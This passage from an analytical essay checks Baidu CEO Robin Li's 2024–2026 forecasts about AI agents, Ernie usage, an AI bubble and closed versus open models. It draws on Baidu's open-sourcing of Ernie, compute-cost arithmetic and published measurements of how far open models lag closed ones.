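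Li conceded much of this at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026. According to TechNode, he said applications had spread less than expected despite heavy spending on infrastructure, rapid progress in models and rising token use. He also said most companies had not yet seen meaningful gains in revenue or profit from AI, according to Yicai's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026).

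Five days earlier, at Baidu World, he had offered an explanation, comparing AI to electricity and saying that companies had replaced the motor without redesigning the factory. He said they should let people and agents share tasks across job boundaries, write down what experienced staff know, and use measured results to improve each round of work. This may well be right, and the gap between one graduate's day and a department's 28.8% is consistent with it. But Baidu sells the agents such a company would need, and the explanation is hard to test because, if a company reorganises and still makes no money, Li can say it didn't reorganise enough.

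The forecast was partly right. Agents spread quickly in the two years after Li made it, but by his own account, the commercial boom that "shining moment" suggested to investors had not arrived.

### Tenfold growth in Ernie calls

In a talk to Baidu executives around May 2024, Li set a mark of 2 billion Ernie calls a day within a year, ten times the 200 million at the time. This was closer to a target than a prediction, but it can be checked against the number of daily calls in about May 2025.

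Daily calls passed 700 million by late September and doubled to 1.5 billion by early November. In its annual results, Baidu (2025) reported about 1.65 billion a day for December, 8.25 times the starting figure. It also reported that calls from outside customers had risen 178% in a quarter.

To reach 2 billion from there, calls had to grow by 21% in five months, or about 4% a month. That was modest compared with Ernie's earlier growth, but DeepSeek released R1 in January, which gave customers a strong alternative. When Baidu (2025) published its first-quarter results on 21 May, just as the year was ending, the operational highlights included no figure for Ernie calls. Companies usually announce it when they pass a round number, so the omission is weak evidence that Ernie fell short, though Baidu may just have begun to prefer other measures.

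The forecast was partly right, because calls grew at least eightfold but tenfold growth is unconfirmed. Even 2 billion calls would have been weak evidence that applications had become common, since one user's request can trigger many calls, and calls come from Baidu's own products as well as from paying customers.

### The bubble

In October 2024, Li told the Harvard Business Review conference that the AI bubble would burst, as the dot-com bubble had, and that only about 1% of AI companies would survive. TechSpot reported that he expected the market to be healthier afterwards and the survivors to offer very valuable products.

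Scoring this would require a list of the AI companies that existed in October 2024 and a rule for those that are bought or change business. The forecast can't be judged yet, because it applies only after a burst, and two years later Li was still describing the bubble as something that "could become a reality" if companies didn't start to profit.

Li said at the APEC summit that AI has a bubble if most companies using it see no growth in profit, according to 财新网's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026). He said in the same speech that most companies had seen none, and 63% of respondents in the McKinsey survey didn't report any gain in profit. By his test, AI already had a bubble in November 2026.

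## Closed models would outpace open ones, and Baidu's release of Ernie

Li argued against open models in four speeches between April and September 2024. On 11 April he told Baidu staff that closed models would keep their lead in capability, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*. The article's Chinese headline includes the claim that opening large models has little point (意义不大). Five days later, at Baidu Create, he forecast that "open-source models will increasingly lag behind", in the English wording of Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024). Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) likewise reports that he predicted closed models would gain "an expanding edge".

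At WAIC in July he talked mostly about cost. He accepted that open models were useful for research and teaching, but said a company that had to be cheaper and more efficient than its rivals should use a commercial closed model. That month he also called open models an "intellectual tax", in TMTPost's translation. The Chinese is almost certainly 智商税, or "IQ tax", slang for money people waste because they don't know better. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) has "wealth trap", probably a garbled version of the same insult. TMTPost (2024) reported that Fu Sheng, who runs the software company Cheetah Mobile, called paid closed models a "stupid tax" at WAIC.

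In the September speech, Li predicted growing differences between models in general. When someone then asked whether open models were catching up with closed ones, he called the question closely related, but in Wallstreetcn's transcript his answer is about efficiency. The April forecast is clear enough to test, but the September one is too vague to score, because among hundreds of models some gaps will widen and others will shrink whatever happens.

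### Who pays for an open model

"Being closed source allows us to make money," Li told his staff in April, in TechNode's translation, adding that only money attracts computing power and talent. The argument is that training a leading model is very expensive, and selling access to it pays for the next one. If customers can download the model for free, fewer will pay, so its developer can't afford to train the next one and falls behind.

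The argument fails if the money comes from somewhere else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a customer who downloads its Qwen models still needs chips to run them. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article, Alibaba also gave developers a lot of free computing power, partly to promote its cloud. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, backed DeepSeek. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both release open models, raised money by listing their shares.

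DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, also challenged the premise by suggesting that a developer might need less money than Li assumed. Fortune described it as comparable to the world's best chatbots at a fraction of their development cost.

Li still had a point, because a developer with no other business needs someone else to fund it. 01.AI, one of the start-ups that backed open models in 2024, gave up training very large models within a year. Even Fu Sheng conceded that closed models might be slightly better because companies had invested so much money and labour in them. But Li said that only closed models could pay for themselves, and by 2026 several Chinese companies had been releasing strong open models for at least two years.

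### The comparison with Linux

Li disagreed with the many people who expected open models to improve the way Linux did. Anyone can read the code of Linux, an operating system, so a programmer who finds a mistake can send back a correction that benefits every user. Li said this doesn't work for large models because nobody can look at one of a model's billions of parameters and see why it has that value. According to Liu, Li pointed out that Meta was still the main developer of its Llama models, although it had invited contributions.

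According to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), he said at WAIC that people who download a model get a pile of parameters without knowing what data went into them or in what proportions. They still have to fine-tune the model and make it safe, and their modified copy doesn't improve when the original does.

He was largely right about this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A company that fine-tunes one version of Qwen has to do the work again if Alibaba then releases a better one.

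But open developers can build on each other's designs even if they can't correct each other's parameters, and Baidu has done so. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model that uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text, and a form of sparse attention that looks up only the most relevant earlier tokens. DeepSeek developed and published both techniques. Baidu added its own changes and published those too. Building on a design is slower than correcting a line of Linux code, and only a few well-equipped laboratories can do it.

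Some users also want to run their own copy of a model. According to Caixin's digest, a team at East China University of Science and Technology built MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support, on open models after considering the cost and privacy risks of closed ones. For a service that handles confidential conversations, keeping the data on its own machines may matter more than automatic upgrades.

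### Size, speed and cost

Li's third premise was that an open model is weaker than a closed model of the same size and needs more parameters to catch up, which make it slower and more expensive to run.

Li's evidence at Create was that Baidu could shrink Ernie 4.0 into small models that did better than open models of equal size, though press reports of the speech give no figures. Developers usually shrink models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. At a Harvard forum that same month, Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company 360, called the idea that open models are inferior "nonsense." A better argument against Li's claim is that open developers can use distillation too, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it released small models trained on R1's answers.

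The claim that more parameters mean higher cost is easier to check. A model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses on a token. If it uses all its parameters every time, doubling its size doubles the computation. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters on each token, called the active parameters, and the computation depends only on those. The table applies this rule to three open models, with parameter counts from The Decoder and Baidu.

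| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Operations per token (billion) | Operations if all parameters were active (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5, largest version | 424 | 47 | 94 | 848 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 74 | 1,342 |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash | 280 | 14 | 28 | 560 |

The largest Ernie 4.5 therefore needs about a ninth of the computation of a model that uses all 424 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, is 58% bigger than Ernie 4.5 but needs about 21% less computation per token. Li recommended mixtures of experts in his speech at Create, though he may have been using the term loosely.

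The calculation leaves out memory. All the parameters have to be loaded even if most of them aren't being used, and at one byte each, 424 billion parameters take up 424 gigabytes, far more than one chip holds. The design removes the disadvantage Li described, but it doesn't give open models an advantage, because closed models can use it too.

In September he made a better argument about cost. He said Baidu kept its Ernie chips more than 90% busy because many customers shared them, and he asked how busy a company's own chips would be if it ran an open model by itself. A hospital that bought the chips for Ernie 4.5 and kept them 10% busy would pay about nine times as much per answer as it would at 90%, which would cancel the whole saving from the mixture of experts.

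But this is an argument against running a model on your own hardware. A cloud company can run an open model for thousands of customers and keep its chips just as busy as Baidu's. *DeepSeek demand shrinking* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Baidu itself was offering models from its rival DeepSeek to businesses on its cloud platform.

The evidence from prices is mixed. Ernie 4.5 Turbo cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 3.2 yuan per million output tokens, well below DeepSeek's prices. By September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on capability and cost 60% as much. The models in each comparison aren't equally good, and companies can sell at a loss to win customers, so prices are only a rough guide to what a model costs to run. Still, these prices make it hard to argue that businesses seeking the lowest cost should always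 choose a closed model.

### How Baidu came to open Ernie

On an earnings call on 18 February 2025, less than a month after R1 came out, Li explained why Baidu would open-source its Ernie 4.5 series. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer* (Li Dan, 2025) quotes him as saying that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption". He said that people try an open model out of curiosity and some keep using it. He added that the decision reflected Baidu's confidence in its technology, and that any model, open or closed, becomes valuable only when it solves real problems at scale.

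Ten months earlier, Li had told his staff that opening a model had little point. Fortune called the plan "a major strategic shift". Baidu had also put R1 into its search engine. Mukherjee's explanation is less flattering than Li's. It holds that Baidu had little choice, because few people were subscribing to Ernie when so many free alternatives existed.

At Create on 25 April 2025, Li said that DeepSeek's models were slower and more expensive than other Chinese ones and hallucinated more, and that demand for text-only models was "shrinking". His criticism of DeepSeek repeated his old argument about cost, but it no longer supported closed models, because some of the other Chinese models were open too. His prediction about demand has not proved accurate, at least for DeepSeek, which still had more demand than it could serve in November 2026.

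On 30 June 2025 Baidu released ten Ernie 4.5 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The smallest had 0.3 billion parameters. In Baidu's tests a version with 300 billion parameters beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on 22 of 28 benchmarks, though both were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants. The Decoder noted that Baidu published no comparison with DeepSeek's R1 or the leading American models. Baidu also left X1, its own reasoning model, out of the release.

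Baidu then went back to keeping its best models closed. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Ernie 5.0, which Baidu presented in November 2025, was proprietary, although the company had just released a smaller open model that handles images. Baidu released Ernie 5.1 in May 2026, again without publishing the weights, according to The Decoder.

Baidu opened the base version of Ernie 5.5 Flash on 5 November 2026, saying it hoped to spare other developers the cost of large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. That is a good answer to Li's 2023 complaint about everyone training the same thing from scratch, and it depends on models being open. On 24 November Baidu released a finished version, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, under Apache 2.0; the base version has separate terms, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context*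 (2026). Baidu's page for *Qianfan-VL* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face now includes the sentence "true simplicity is rooted in open source".

Baidu's release of Ernie doesn't prove that Li's forecast was wrong, because a company's strategy is poor evidence about the gap between open and closed models. A company that has fallen behind loses little by giving away a model that few people would pay for, so Baidu might have opened Ernie even if open models were falling further behind closed ones. For the same reason, its decision to keep Ernie 5.0 closed doesn't show that the forecast was right.

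Baidu's change of strategy is more relevant to Li's claim that opening a model makes no business sense, because that claim was about what companies like Baidu should do, and Li gave a commercial reason for opening Ernie. Baidu opened a model again more than a year later, after seeing the results of the first release. Li could still have been mistaken the second time, and a rise in adoption is not the same as a profit. But even in 2024, when Li made the claim, Alibaba had a sensible commercial reason to open its models, because it could sell the computing power to run them.

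Li's general claim that closed models would outpace open ones was wrong. A more plausible, narrower version is that a company that depends on selling access to its best model shouldn't give that model away. Baidu's treatment of Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 fits this version, as does the practice of the leading American laboratories.

### The size of the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found a lag of about a year, and TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Epoch AI later measured the average lag on an index that combined many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity. The most recent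 estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with earlier closed ones.

| Date | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | about 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| First half of 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months, cybersecurity only |
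| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so small changes between them mean little, but the fall from about a year to three or four months is too large to dismiss. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index throughout and shows a similar pattern. The lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

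Some evidence supports Li. In September 2024 he warned that developers train for the tests, so models can look closer than they are in real use. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions, as one would expect if he was right about the tests. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and, by its measure, widened somewhat afterwards. Six or seven months is a long time in cybersecurity, although Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM 5.3 could already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

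Each month of lag also represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace, as METR estimated Anthropic had, a three-month lag would represent about as much progress as a six-month lag did before, which is still only half the 2024 lag.

Li also told his staff that a company that always stayed six months ahead of its competitors would win, with perhaps 70% of the market against 20% or 10% for a rival. In 2024 closed models were twelve months ahead of open ones. By December 2026 their lead had shrunk to about three months, except in areas such as cybersecurity.

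Li's claim in April 2024 that the best models were closed was right for the United States and probably for China too, although Caixin's digest mentions a designer who found Alibaba's open Qwen-72B as accurate as the closed models he had considered. Closed models also kept their lead, as Li predicted. In September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. Even in China the lead had not disappeared. On a test of web development, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview ranked second among open models but fourth among Chinese ones, according to ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), so at least two of the three Chinese models above it were closed.

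Li's forecast that open models would fall further behind was wrong. They were about a year behind when he made it, and within 18 months they had closed most of the gap.
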